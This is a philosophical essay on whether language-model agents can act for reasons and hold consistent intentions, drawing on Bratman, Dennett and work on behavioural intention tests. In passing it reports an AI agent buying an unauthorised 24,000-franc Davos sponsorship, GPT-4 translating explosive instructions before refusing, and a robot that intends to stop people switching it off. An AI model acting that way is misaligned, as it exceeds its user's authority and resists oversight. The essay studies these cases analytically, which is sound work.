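# Can Artificial Agents Act for Reasons and Keep Their Plans Consistent?

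## What philosophers ask of an agent: reasons, intentions and consistent plans

In philosophy, an agent is something that acts, rather than something that things merely happen to. The philosophy of action studies this difference. Much of it concerns actions that a person can explain by giving a reason, such as crossing town because the pharmacy there stays open late. Philosophers who write about such actions require the agent to act for reasons and to have intentions that fit with one another, with its beliefs about the world, and with the steps it takes to carry them out.

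Both demands come from thinking about human beings. Whether software can meet them has become a practical question, because engineers now build programs that book travel, write and run code, and send messages over many steps without a person approving each one. Philosophers disagree about the answer. Some would judge a program only by its behavior, others would look for the right kind of internal state, and a third group thinks that acting for a reason requires a commitment or self-knowledge that no machine has.

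### Acting for a reason

Philosophers distinguish normative reasons from motivating reasons. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone notices it. A motivating reason is a consideration in light of which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and if the minister acts because of that fact, it is also her motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That is her motivating reason, but it gives her, as minister, no normative reason to introduce the tax. A normative reason can also fail to motivate. In an example of Parfit's, a man about to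 jump into a canal has an excellent reason not to, because the canal is frozen, but the reason does not motivate him because he hasn't noticed the ice.

Philosophers also use a third notion, the explanatory reason, which explains an action but need not be anything the agent considered. Shakespeare's Othello kills Desdemona in the light of her supposed infidelity. She has been faithful, so the killing is explained by his belief that she was unfaithful. The distinction matters for machines because an engineer can often explain an output by pointing to a setting or a quirk in the training data, but that explanation doesn't establish whether the system acted in the light of anything.

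Most later work on acting for a reason starts from Donald Davidson's essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, divides Davidson's account into two conditions. The first is that giving someone's reason means citing a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind and a belief that the action is of that kind. "Pro attitude" is Davidson's term for wanting, valuing, feeling obliged and whatever else draws a person towards such actions. For example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes that Gus can give him one. This pair of attitudes justifies the action in the thin sense that going had something in its favour from Larry's point of view, even if Gus is a terrible barber. The second condition is that the pair causes the action.

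Davidson added a cause because a person can have two reasons for an action and act on only one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, for example, Larry might also want a bottle of cream soda and know that Gus sells it. Either pair of attitudes would make sense of his walk to the shop. If he went for the haircut and not for the soda, something must make that true, and Davidson proposed that the first pair caused the walk and the second did not. As Kietzmann points out, this is an inference to the best explanation, and it holds only while nobody has a better one. On G. H. von Wright's rival account, the reason that explains an action is the one that agrees with the agent's self-understanding and best fits the agent's character and life history. Davidson himself saw that a reason can cause an action in the wrong way, since a climber's wish to be rid of the man on his rope might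 unnerve him so much that he lets go without meaning to.

Six years earlier, Elizabeth Anscombe had given a very different account in *Intention* (1957). She defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, namely the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. Much of her account concerns when the question does not apply, and Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, collects three such cases. The first is when a person does not know he is doing something. A man who sprays his lawn with grass killer, believing it is weed killer, sprays the lawn intentionally but does not intentionally spray it with grass killer. The second is when a movement is involuntary, like a sleeper's sudden jerk, so there is no reason to ask for. The third is when the answer gives mere evidence or a mere cause instead of a reason: a woman who supports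 "I will go for a run" with evidence that she usually does is predicting her own behaviour. The question does apply when the answer is "no particular reason", much as the question of how much money is in one's pocket applies when the answer is "none". On Singh's reading, then, a person can act intentionally without acting for a reason.

Anscombe's best-known example is a man moving his arm up and down. Asked repeatedly why, he answers that he is working a pump, that he is pumping water to the house, and that the water is poisoned and he means to kill the people who live there. Millgram (2026), in *The Intention of Intention*, compares the answers to nested dolls, because each wider description of the action includes the narrower one. The man must see each layer as a way of bringing about the next. Someone who says that he is going upstairs to get his camera, when he knows that it is in the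 basement, has not explained how going upstairs would get him the camera. The series also ends at some point. The poisoner hopes that the deaths will lead to a better world, but he has no working idea of how, so that hope is not part of what he is doing.

Anscombe denied that reasons are causes. On her view, they show what made sense of the action to the person doing it, who knows what she is doing without observing herself. Her disagreement with Davidson matters in practice when the agent is a machine. An investigator who follows Davidson will want the causal history of the action and will treat the agent's own explanation as testimony that could be wrong. For Anscombe, the agent's answers to the question "Why?" reveal an order of means and ends that belongs to the action itself. This view is reasonable for people, who are mostly held to what they say they are doing, but it is harder to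 defend for a program that produces fluent answers to any "Why?"

Both accounts can use the notion of reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when they differ. The encyclopedia's article on action gives an example of how one might test for it. Mary eats asparagus, which is both delicious and healthy. She would have eaten it even if it had no taste, but not if it had been unhealthy, so health was her reason. Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon use the example to try to identify her reason without appealing to causes, but a follower of Davidson can accept the same facts as evidence about what caused her action. The test therefore suits experimenters, who can vary a consideration and observe what changes without first deciding who is right about causation.

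The test has limits. A thermostat also responds differently when the temperature differs, but hardly anyone would say it recognises a reason to turn on the heating. Whether machines can act for reasons depends partly on what "recognise" means. An agent can also respond to some reasons and not others, like a driver who slows down for police cars but not for schoolchildren.

### Why an intention is more than a strong desire

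Davidson's 1963 account had no separate place for intentions. To mention the intention with which someone acted was to redescribe the act in terms of a belief and a pro attitude. But people also intend things they have not begun to do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), someone intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book, so there is no act to redescribe. Davidson came to accept such cases. Michael Bratman, whose *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* appeared in 1987, made them the starting point of a theory, and he writes in *Two Faces of Intention* that "we are planning creatures."

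An intention, in Bratman's sense, is a state that settles what an agent will do and guides the agent's later reasoning and action. A desire only inclines the agent to act, so a man can want clean teeth, believe that he must visit the dentist to get them, and still stay at home for years. An agent can also form an intention when her desires are equally strong, so an intention isn't just the strongest desire. Suppose that someone with one holiday a year finds Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally attractive. She can still decide on Daytona Beach, and she then treats the choice as settled and can start looking at hotels.

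Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons for deciding in advance rather than waiting until the day. First, people are not "frictionless deliberators". Thinking takes time, and people often have little of it when they need to act. Second, people need to coordinate with others and with their future selves, which is impossible if nobody knows what anyone will do until they do it.

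Bratman gives the example of a flight home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. Once he intends to take it, he stops weighing whether to go and has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. This intention, together with his others, also rules out some options. He need not consider the afternoon limousine, for example, because he plans to meet an old friend that afternoon. That leaves a taxi and a bus. He considers speed, comfort and cost only at this stage, when he has two options to compare instead of the dozens there might have been.

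Bratman argues that intentions provide the framework inside which an agent weighs reasons. The framework has authority because agents who keep to it do better over the long run at getting what they rationally want. He rejects the view that an intention is itself an extra reason, so that deciding to fly gives someone one more reason to fly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that a foolish decision could then tip the balance in its own favour and so make itself sensible. He also objects that an extra reason could be outweighed like any other, whereas the demand to take the means to one's ends is strict. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, among others, doubt that there are any such requirements beyond the ordinary reasons for acting.

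None of this depends on the agent being human. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) applied the theory to the design of artificial agents, because a robot also takes time to compute and the world may change while it does. They stressed that plans should be partial. An agent that settles every detail far ahead will waste effort on details that have to change when circumstances do. Partial plans are also less likely to conflict. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not necessarily with a plan merely to buy the book, since a credit card would do.

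### Four requirements and one trip

A plan must meet several conditions to be effective. Suppose an assistant, Marta, arranges travel for a professor in Madrid. She is a person, so we can assume for now that she has intentions. On Monday she decides to put the professor on the 18:00 flight to Vienna on Thursday, because his conference there opens at 09:00 on Friday. She also still has a plan, made weeks ago, for him to host a dinner for donors in Madrid at 19:00 that Thursday. In the notation used here, I(A) means "the agent intends to bring about A", B(p) means "the agent believes that p", and ◇ means "it is possible that".

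Marta's two plans break the requirement of consistency among intentions: it must be possible to carry out everything the agent intends.

◇(A₁ & A₂ & … & Aₙ), where A₁ to Aₙ are all the things the agent intends

Marta, the professor, cannot be both on a flight and at dinner in Madrid at 19:00. She may *want* both without being at fault, and may regret whichever she gives up, but she is at fault if she *intends* both. If she keeps intending both, each plan will undermine the other, and neither her colleagues nor Marta on Thursday can make further plans based on what she has decided.

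Suppose she notices and moves the donors to a lunch in the country that ends at 16:30. The two intentions no longer conflict in themselves. But Marta believes that the drive to the airport takes ninety minutes and that the airline closes its desk at 17:15, so she now breaks the requirement of consistency with beliefs. According to Bratman and colleagues, an agent's plans, taken together, must be ones she could carry out in a world where her beliefs are true.

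◇(A₁ & … & Aₙ & p₁ & … & pₘ), where p₁ to pₘ are all the things the agent believes

The requirement applies even when the beliefs are false. If the drive really takes forty minutes, Marta's plans are still inconsistent with what she believes, and she ought to change an intention or check the route. She may not decide to believe in a faster road because it would be convenient. The two consistency requirements together make up what philosophers call plan consistency, and both apply to the whole set of intentions. Suppose Marta means to keep the trip under 900 euros and expects the flight to cost 400, the hotel 300 and the conference fee 300. Any two of these purchases fit the limit, but all three together cost 1,000 euros, so checking her plans two at a time would miss the inconsistency.

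The third requirement is means-end coherence. An agent who intends an end must also intend the means that she believes she must now intend in order to reach it. As a formula it is a forbidden combination:

not [I(E) & B(reaching E requires intending M now) & not I(M)]

The airline will cancel the professor's seat unless it has his passport number by midnight on Tuesday, and Marta does not have the number. On Monday she can leave open how she will get it, because a plan can be partial without being incoherent. By half past eleven on Tuesday night, she knows that she must write to him now or lose the seat, and her plan is incoherent if she still intends to keep the seat but does not intend to write. She can satisfy the formula either by forming the intention to write or by giving up on the flight. Bratman came to accept this reading, which he took from John Broome. On this reading, the requirement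 rules out a combination of attitudes, and no one is required to take the means to an end they ought to drop.

Last comes stability, the requirement that an intention persist unless the agent has reason to reconsider it.

if I(A) at time t₁, and no reason to reconsider A arises between t₁ and t₂, then I(A) at t₂

The hard part is what counts as a reason to reconsider. Davidson had likened an intention to "an interim report", a verdict on present information that loses its claim once the information changes. Bratman thought this made intentions too flimsy. Some news does oblige an agent to think again: if the airline cancels the 18:00 flight, Marta cannot rationally go on intending to put the professor on it. Other news merely invites a second look. On Wednesday a rival airline offers the same journey for twenty euros less. By then Marta has booked a car to meet the 18:00 flight and told the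 hosts in Vienna when to expect him, and changing the flight means redoing all of that. If she reopened the question she might well prefer the cheaper ticket. She can still be right not to reopen it, because on Bratman's account reconsidering pays only when

(value of the better option − value of the original plan) > cost of reconsidering

People don't calculate every time whether a plan is worth reconsidering, since doing so would use up the effort that the plan was meant to save. Bratman held that they rely instead on habits of reconsideration, and that a habit is reasonable if it serves them well enough over the long run. An agent can reconsider too much, by reopening every plan, or too little, by keeping to a travel plan after the flight is cancelled.

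A person can pursue two incompatible things without breaking any of these rules. If both evening flights are full, Marta may put the professor on both waiting lists and use whichever seat opens up first. On Bratman's view of such cases, she intends to try for each flight, but she does not intend that he take the first or that he take the second. So two incompatible requests in someone's records do not prove that the person's plans were inconsistent.

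All four requirements belong to structural rationality, which concerns how well an agent's attitudes fit together, not whether each is good in itself. A failure of fit is easy to confuse with other failures. If Marta plans to charge a private beach holiday to the university, and has forged receipts, a believable story and every booking in order, her plan is coherent even though her goal is bad. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a milder case of the same kind, taken from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. A man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and woke to find that it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Nothing in the story shows that the agent's plan was inconsistent, and buying a sponsorship may be quite a good way of getting into Davos, but the man had never authorised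 it.

Lack of skill is different from inconsistency. If Marta misreads the timetable and believes that the plane leaves at 20:00, she may send the professor to the airport at 18:30, and he will miss his flight even though her plan is consistent with her beliefs. An inconsistent plan can also succeed. If the donors had called off their dinner on Wednesday, the trip would have gone smoothly, although Marta had spent two days intending things that could not both happen. Task completion is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent's plans are consistent.

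### Where a language model agent might keep a plan or a reason

Most current candidates for artificial agency are built on language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function, trained to predict the next piece of a text. On its own, it produces some text and stops. A language model agent is such a model run in a loop. An ordinary program gives the model a task and a record of what has happened so far. The model writes some reasoning and then a request in a fixed format, for example to search for flights on Thursday. The program carries out the request with the appropriate tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes that the task is complete or the program reaches a limit. In Yao's example, an agent told to book the cheapest flight for a conference may search several airlines, compare prices, enter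 the payment details and buy the ticket without further input from the user.

If this system had Marta's job and planned to put the professor on the 18:00 flight, where would the plan be? One candidate is the weights, the numbers (usually many billions) that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while the agent works. They can hardly contain Monday's decision about Thursday's flight, since they are the same on Tuesday as they were the week before. They could hold a more general tendency, such as checking the calendar before booking, but that is closer to the habits Bratman describes than to an intention about a particular trip.

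The activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular piece of text. They do change with the task, and they could contain a state that marks the flight as settled and guides the later steps. But an observer cannot read that state directly from the numbers, and the activations are lost when the program starts a new session, except for whatever the model can rebuild from the text it receives.

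The reasoning text, or chain of thought, is what the model writes before its answer or action. It might contain the sentence "The 18:00 flight gets him there the night before, so I will book that one", which looks like both an intention and a motivating reason. The sentence can influence what the model writes next, because it becomes part of the model's input. It is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the booking, but a reader cannot tell this from the wording.

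A program can also store files, such as a to-do list, a calendar entry, or a note that it saves on Monday and feeds back to the model on Tuesday. These files are the closest equivalent to Marta's diary, and they outlast any single session. But a note can last without giving the model a stable intention. If the model reads the note every morning and still compares all the flights from scratch, the note has not settled the choice of flight.

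Marta chose the Thursday flight because the conference opens at nine on Friday. An experimenter can check whether the software agent has the same reason by moving the opening to Friday afternoon and seeing whether it now books a Friday morning flight. A change in the booking is some evidence that the agent responds to the opening time, though it leaves open whether the opening time influenced the booking through the activations, the written reasoning or both. Yao, writing about legal liability, proposes that courts work from the log of the interaction, because methods for reading a network's internal states are not yet good enough to serve as evidence. That is sensible advice for a judge, but it will not satisfy a philosopher who thinks that an intention is an inner state with a particular causal role, since on that view the log is at best a trace of the intention.

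The places can also conflict, for example if the file still lists the 18:00 flight while Wednesday's reasoning text sets out steps towards a later one. The agent's plans are inconsistent only if both entries express intentions it holds at the same time. If the program stopped feeding the file to the model on Tuesday, the file's entry no longer guides what the agent does, and the agent has at most changed its plan.

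## The view that coherent behaviour is enough

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them to it makes the best sense of its behaviour. Suppose we can explain the travel software's bookings, and predict what it will do when an airline cancels a flight, by assuming that it intends to get the professor to Vienna by Friday morning. On this view, the software does intend to get him there, whichever parts of the machine produce its behaviour. An interpretationist would therefore not search the weights, the activations, the reasoning text or the stored files for its plan.

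### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett gave the view its best-known form in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which described three ways of predicting a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, one works from the state of its circuits and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one works from its program and assumes that nothing breaks down. From the intentional stance, one predicts that the computer will make the best move, given the goals of chess and the information it has. By 1971, even the designers of the best chess computers could no longer predict their moves from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine much like an intelligent human player.

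At that time Dennett claimed only that such predictions work, and left aside whether the computer "really" has beliefs. Twenty years later, in *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that the patterns people pick out when they attribute beliefs are real, in a sense he took from the mathematics of randomness. Anyone can transmit a picture made of 900 black and white dots by listing every dot. If the dots form five black bars with a few stray dots, a shorter message can describe the bars and then list the strays. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody has found that description. If the dots are pure noise, there is no pattern because no description is shorter than the list.

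Dennett applied this idea to a chess player built in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. A large enough arrangement of cells can compute anything a computer can, so some arrangement plays chess. An observer who knows the rule can predict every cell perfectly, but only by tracking trillions of them through hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who sees the arrangement as a chess player can predict the next move in their head, but will sometimes be wrong. People predict one another in the same way. It is easy to predict that a man will duck if you throw a brick at him, but hopeless to do so by tracing the light to his eye and the signals along his nerves. Astrologers also see patterns, but Dennett remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on them.

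Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, add two considerations in the view's favour. Ancient people correctly attributed beliefs and intentions to each other while holding badly mistaken theories of the body. Aliens that behaved much as we do could plausibly have beliefs even if their insides were nothing like ours. Anyone who ties intentions to a particular inner structure needs to explain both cases.

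### Why incoherent behaviour supports no attribution

The intentional stance works only if we assume that the system is rational. In one of Dennett's examples, a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. To predict that it will go for the cheese, we need to know what it sees and wants, and also assume that it will do what makes sense given both. Without that assumption, we could not use its beliefs and desires to rule out any behaviour.

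Coherence is therefore built into the view. Imagine that the travel software books Vienna on Monday, cancels on Tuesday, books Oslo on Wednesday and then books Vienna again, without any new information. Saying that it wanted Vienna, stopped wanting it, wanted Oslo and then changed its mind takes as long as listing the bookings, and doesn't help us predict what it will do on Thursday. In Dennett's terms, the bookings have no pattern, so we have no grounds for attributing any goal to the software.

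The view allows some inconsistency. Lederman and Mahowald imagine telling a language model that Lu is a professor of French history. The model then says that Lu teaches, holds office hours and reads French, as one would expect if it believed this. Suppose it also makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard. Attributing a belief to the model is still useful, because it lets us predict that the model will place Lu's office in Cambridge. If the model's further answers about Lu were wildly inconsistent, the attribution would stop being useful, and if its answers on every subject were like that, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald set no threshold, so a verdict on a given model depends partly on measurements of coherence, such as those researchers have since made of models' preferences.

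The assumption of rationality also makes it hard to show that an agent's plans are inconsistent. Dennett observes that when a prediction fails, we first revise our view of what the agent knows or wants, and only later doubt its rationality. Suppose the software books the professor on the 18:00 flight and leaves the Madrid dinner in his calendar. It may intend both, but it may instead have dropped the dinner without deleting the entry, or not know that the dinner is in Madrid. An interpreter trying to make sense of its behaviour will prefer one of the last two readings. One clash is therefore rarely enough to show inconsistency, which we can attribute to an agent only if its other plans mostly fit together.

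### Names that nobody had used before

Lederman and Mahowald use interpretationism to solve a puzzle about language. Some researchers compare language models to libraries or printing presses, which pass on what people have written and have no beliefs or intentions of their own. Lederman and Mahowald call this view bibliotechnism. On this view, "Shakespeare" in a model's output refers to the poet, as it does on a photocopy, because somebody who meant the poet wrote the name first. Lederman and Mahowald show that the view can also allow for new sentences, which inherit their meaning if the words come from human text and the model reliably preserves its intelligibility.

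New names are harder to account for. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts about them. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but it cannot have inherited that reference from the training data if nobody there had used it for him. The puzzle is sharper when a model draws a picture with keyboard characters, names its parts and then uses those names to describe it. Nobody can have named the parts earlier, because the picture did not exist until the model drew it.

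On a standard theory, which Saul Kripke made famous, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for a particular thing. If GPT-4 intended to call Robespierre "Marion Starlight", there is no puzzle about how the name refers to him. A bibliotechnist must find the intention somewhere else. The user who typed the request might have it, but a random process could produce the same request, and the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre. Perhaps the reader's understanding gives the name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald reply with the example of a frog that croaks only before rain and whose croak happens to sound like "rain". English speakers could learn about the weather from the frog, but its croak would not be a word.

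None of this proves the conclusion, and Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with denying that the new names refer. The intentions involved are also modest. A system that uses an invented name correctly for a page must keep to one decision for a few hundred words. That takes a little stability, but much less than keeping to a plan from Monday to Thursday.

### A test for intention

"Best makes sense of its behaviour" is too vague for an engineer who wants to know what a particular program intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, started from the idea that someone intends an outcome of an action if they would not have taken the action had it made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, developed this idea into a definition for machine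 learning systems. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some alternative action would be at least as good for the agent, provided that the alternative were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome.

Suppose a delivery robot stands in front of a closed door and can push it or wait. An open door is worth 10 points to the robot, and pushing uses energy worth 3 points. Pushing also makes the hinge squeak loudly, which is worth 0 points.

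| The robot's choice | What will happen anyway | Value of open door | Cost of pushing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Nothing | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Wait | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | The door opens | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait | The squeak sounds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Normally the robot pushes, because 7 is more than 0. If the door were going to open anyway, waiting would be worth 10 and the robot would not pay to push. The robot therefore intends the opening. If the squeak were going to sound anyway, say from a loudspeaker, waiting would still be worth 0 and the robot would still push. The noise is a side effect, even though the robot knew it would happen. In general, where a is what the agent does, a′ is an alternative and Y is a set of outcomes, the agent intends the outcomes in Y if

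value of a ≤ value of a′ when a′ is certain to bring about Y as well

and no smaller part of Y would be enough. For the opening this gives 7 ≤ 10, which is true, and for the squeak 7 ≤ 0, which is false. The opening and the squeak together also give 7 ≤ 10, but the opening is enough by itself, so the squeak drops out.

The definition uses sets because agents can have several reasons at once. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Suppose each death is worth 50 to him and he is sure he will escape jail. If Rufus were going to die anyway, planting the bomb would still be worth 100 and doing nothing only 50, so Louis would go ahead. He would also go ahead if only Sibella were going to die anyway. If we checked the deaths one at a time, we would therefore conclude that he intended neither. He has nothing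 to gain from the bomb only if both would die anyway, so he intends both deaths.

Ward and colleagues also allow for luck. Suppose that on one morning in five a caretaker opens the door just as the robot arrives, and the robot cannot predict which mornings those are. Pushing every day is worth 7 on average and waiting is worth 2. If the door were certain to open on the mornings without the caretaker, waiting would be worth 10, which is more than pushing is worth. The door opening on those mornings is therefore enough to explain why the robot pushes, so on the caretaker's mornings the robot does not intentionally open the door, although it pushes just as hard. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had instead treated the best outcome that the agent thought possible as the intended one. Ward and colleagues object that an agent might then intend something it cannot influence, such as a video app's user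 falling asleep with the app still running.

These calculations depend on the robot's own values, which an observer rarely knows. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition that uses behaviour alone, testing whether the agent acts differently once the outcome is guaranteed. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always does what is best for it, however the world changes, and that chooses an action over the alternative only when the action is strictly better. The door example illustrates half of the proof. If such a robot stops pushing once the door is certain to open, waiting must then be at least as good as pushing, which is what the first definition requires.

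The test concerns the intention *with which* an agent acts, so it bears on motivating reasons. It also covers means. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to stop people from switching it off, because it would skip either step if the result were guaranteed anyway. But the test cannot detect a failure of means-end coherence. If Marta intends to keep the professor's seat but not to write for his passport number, she does nothing. She would also do nothing if the seat were safe, so an observer using the test would find no intention to keep it. The definition also covers only a single decision, which may be the choice of a whole policy, and leaves open whether an agent would keep to an intention over several days.

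### Coins, bananas and explosives

Ward and colleagues first applied the test to agents that had learned the video game CoinRun by trial and error. The player runs to the right, past obstacles, to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When other researchers put the coin in front of it, it ran on to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for running there. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, did not run on to the end when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. This is a convincing use of the test because the two agents had different goals that could only be distinguished by changing the levels.

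The team also tried the test on GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that the first answer was intended to get the user to seek help. In another trial, they gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, and kept hinting if the user had mentioned an apple. When it was told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first.

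These are single conversations, and the researchers had to judge whether a reply had changed in meaning. They also report a case where the test goes wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it refused once the user was certain to know how. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or that it may have understood all along and the extra sentence led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful.

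On either explanation, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. An experimenter can guarantee that a door is open by wedging it, but in a conversation the experimenter has to *say* that something is certain, which gives the model new text to react to. The aspirin result has the same weakness, since mentioning an ambulance might change the answer in several ways.

### Lookup tables, rival goals and thermostats

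The best-known objection to judging minds by behaviour is a thought experiment that Ned Block published in 1981. In it, a machine stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length and looks up each reply as it is needed. The machine would behave just as an intelligent speaker does, but few people would credit it with intentions. It would also pass Ward and colleagues' test, because its table would contain the right response to a door that is going to open anyway.

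Lederman and Mahowald discuss a similar case, ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Even if ELIZA fooled someone for an hour, they argue, the hypothesis that it is a lookup table would explain its behaviour better, because that hypothesis also predicts its mistakes. But this argument depends on the mistakes, and Block's machine makes none. An interpretationist can also reply that nobody could build such a machine. If a user had only a thousand things to say at each of twenty turns, the table would need about 10⁶⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the Earth. Language models, with their billions of weights, therefore cannot be tables of this kind, which is a good reason to set the example aside when judging real systems. But the objection still seems right about what intentions *are*, because if the imaginary machine has none, behaviour alone does not settle whether a system has intentions.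 Nicholas Shea, among others, also requires inner mechanisms that keep a system's states coherent.

A second difficulty is that several sets of goals may fit the same behaviour. On levels with the coin at the far right, "get the coin" and "reach the end" fit equally well. Moving the coin made it possible to tell them apart, and more experiments of this kind will often narrow the choice. But some of the ambiguity comes from which alternative the observer compares the action with. In another example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but if it is a job at the same pay that would please his parents, he intends only to impress her.

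Dennett accepts that we may never be able to narrow the possible interpretations to one. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman named Ella. Each predicts her well over the long run and treats the failures as noise, but their predictions sometimes differ, including on whether she will kill herself. Dennett holds that both patterns could be equally real, with no deeper fact to decide between them. This is awkward for plan consistency, because if Ella's plans conflict on Brown's reading and fit together on Jones's, there may be no fact about whether she was inconsistent.

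Finally, the view may be too permissive. According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming it will act rationally. A review in the London Review of Books, *Dennett's Ark*, notes that Dennett sometimes includes even a thermostat. A thermostat also does well on the behavioural test, since it leaves the boiler off if another heater keeps the room warm and does not respond to a recording of the boiler's hum.

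Lederman and Mahowald's standard for a good explanation gives one way to avoid attributing desires to things like apples and thermostats. They judge an explanation by its accuracy, by the range of circumstances it covers and by how easily one can derive predictions from it. We can't predict anything by saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground, since we have no independent way to tell when it wants to fall. "It switches on below 20 degrees" explains a thermostat as briefly as any talk of desires and at least as accurately, so attributing a desire to it gains nothing. For a language model, the full explanation in terms of weights and training data is too long for anyone to use, so attributing desires can help. Ward and colleagues reply that attributing intentions is more appropriate the better one can model a system as a rational agent. Both replies are reasonable, but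 they make it easy for a system to count as having intentions. Lederman and Mahowald accept this. They point out that many philosophers already grant beliefs and desires to fish, and that few people worry about fish being superintelligent.

### Reading a model's insides still takes behaviour

Researchers can now examine a language model's activations directly. Goldstein and Levinstein, in a survey of whether ChatGPT has a mind, count complete access to a model's insides as an advantage over the human case. But Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that inference from behaviour is still necessary, because nobody can tell what an internal state is without seeing what the system does in varied circumstances.

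They give the example of belief and acceptance. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. A common way to look for beliefs in a model is to train a small program, called a probe, to detect from the model's activations whether it is processing a true or a false statement. If the probe succeeds, the state it has found might be a belief, but it might also be an acceptance, which would guide the model's output and fit with its other states too. Philosophers distinguish the two by changing the circumstances, because acceptance varies with practical stakes while belief responds to evidence. A probe trained on a list of true and false sentences does not make that comparison.

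The same problem arises with intentions. Iwan Williams has examined experiments in which a model settles on a word to end a rhyming couplet before it writes the line, but a second candidate word continues to influence the line. Williams takes this as evidence against a real commitment, since an intention should settle which word to use. Friedman and Duede answer that people often carry out one plan while keeping a fallback open. Someone who books a refundable ticket, for example, may still fully intend to travel. To find out which description fits the model, researchers would have to test what it does when the first word becomes unusable, and whether it returns to the second word even when the first still works.

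This argument only partly supports interpretationism. If measurements of internal states mean little until behaviour shows what those states do, then behaviour is necessary evidence for intentions. But having intentions may still take more than behaving the right way, and Friedman and Duede do not claim otherwise. They propose studying how models behave across many kinds of conversation, with different tools and amounts of accumulated text, while largely setting aside whether the models have mental states.

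## The view that an agent needs real inner intentions and something that keeps them consistent

We may need to observe an agent's behaviour to find out what it intends, even if its intentions do not consist in behaviour. According to representational realism, having beliefs and intentions requires internal states with the right content and causal role. A state's content is what it stands for, and its causal role is what causes it and what it causes. On this view, the travel software intends to put the professor on the 18:00 flight only if some state inside it stands for his being on that flight and helps cause the booking. Block's lookup table could make the same booking, but it has only a stored reply, so a realist can deny that it intends anything.

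There is good evidence that language models have internal states that stand for things. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that models satisfy the conditions of each of the leading theories of what makes a state a representation. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Li's team then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

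The probe might have worked out the board from traces of the moves in the activations. To rule this out, the researchers edited the activations to represent a different board. The model's predicted moves changed accordingly, even when this made them illegal on the real board. The realist definition requires both content and a causal role, and the probe was evidence of the first and the edit of the second. But a state that tracks a board is at most something like a belief. Agents also need states that represent goals, and they usually have several goals at once.

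### Why separate goals need not fit together

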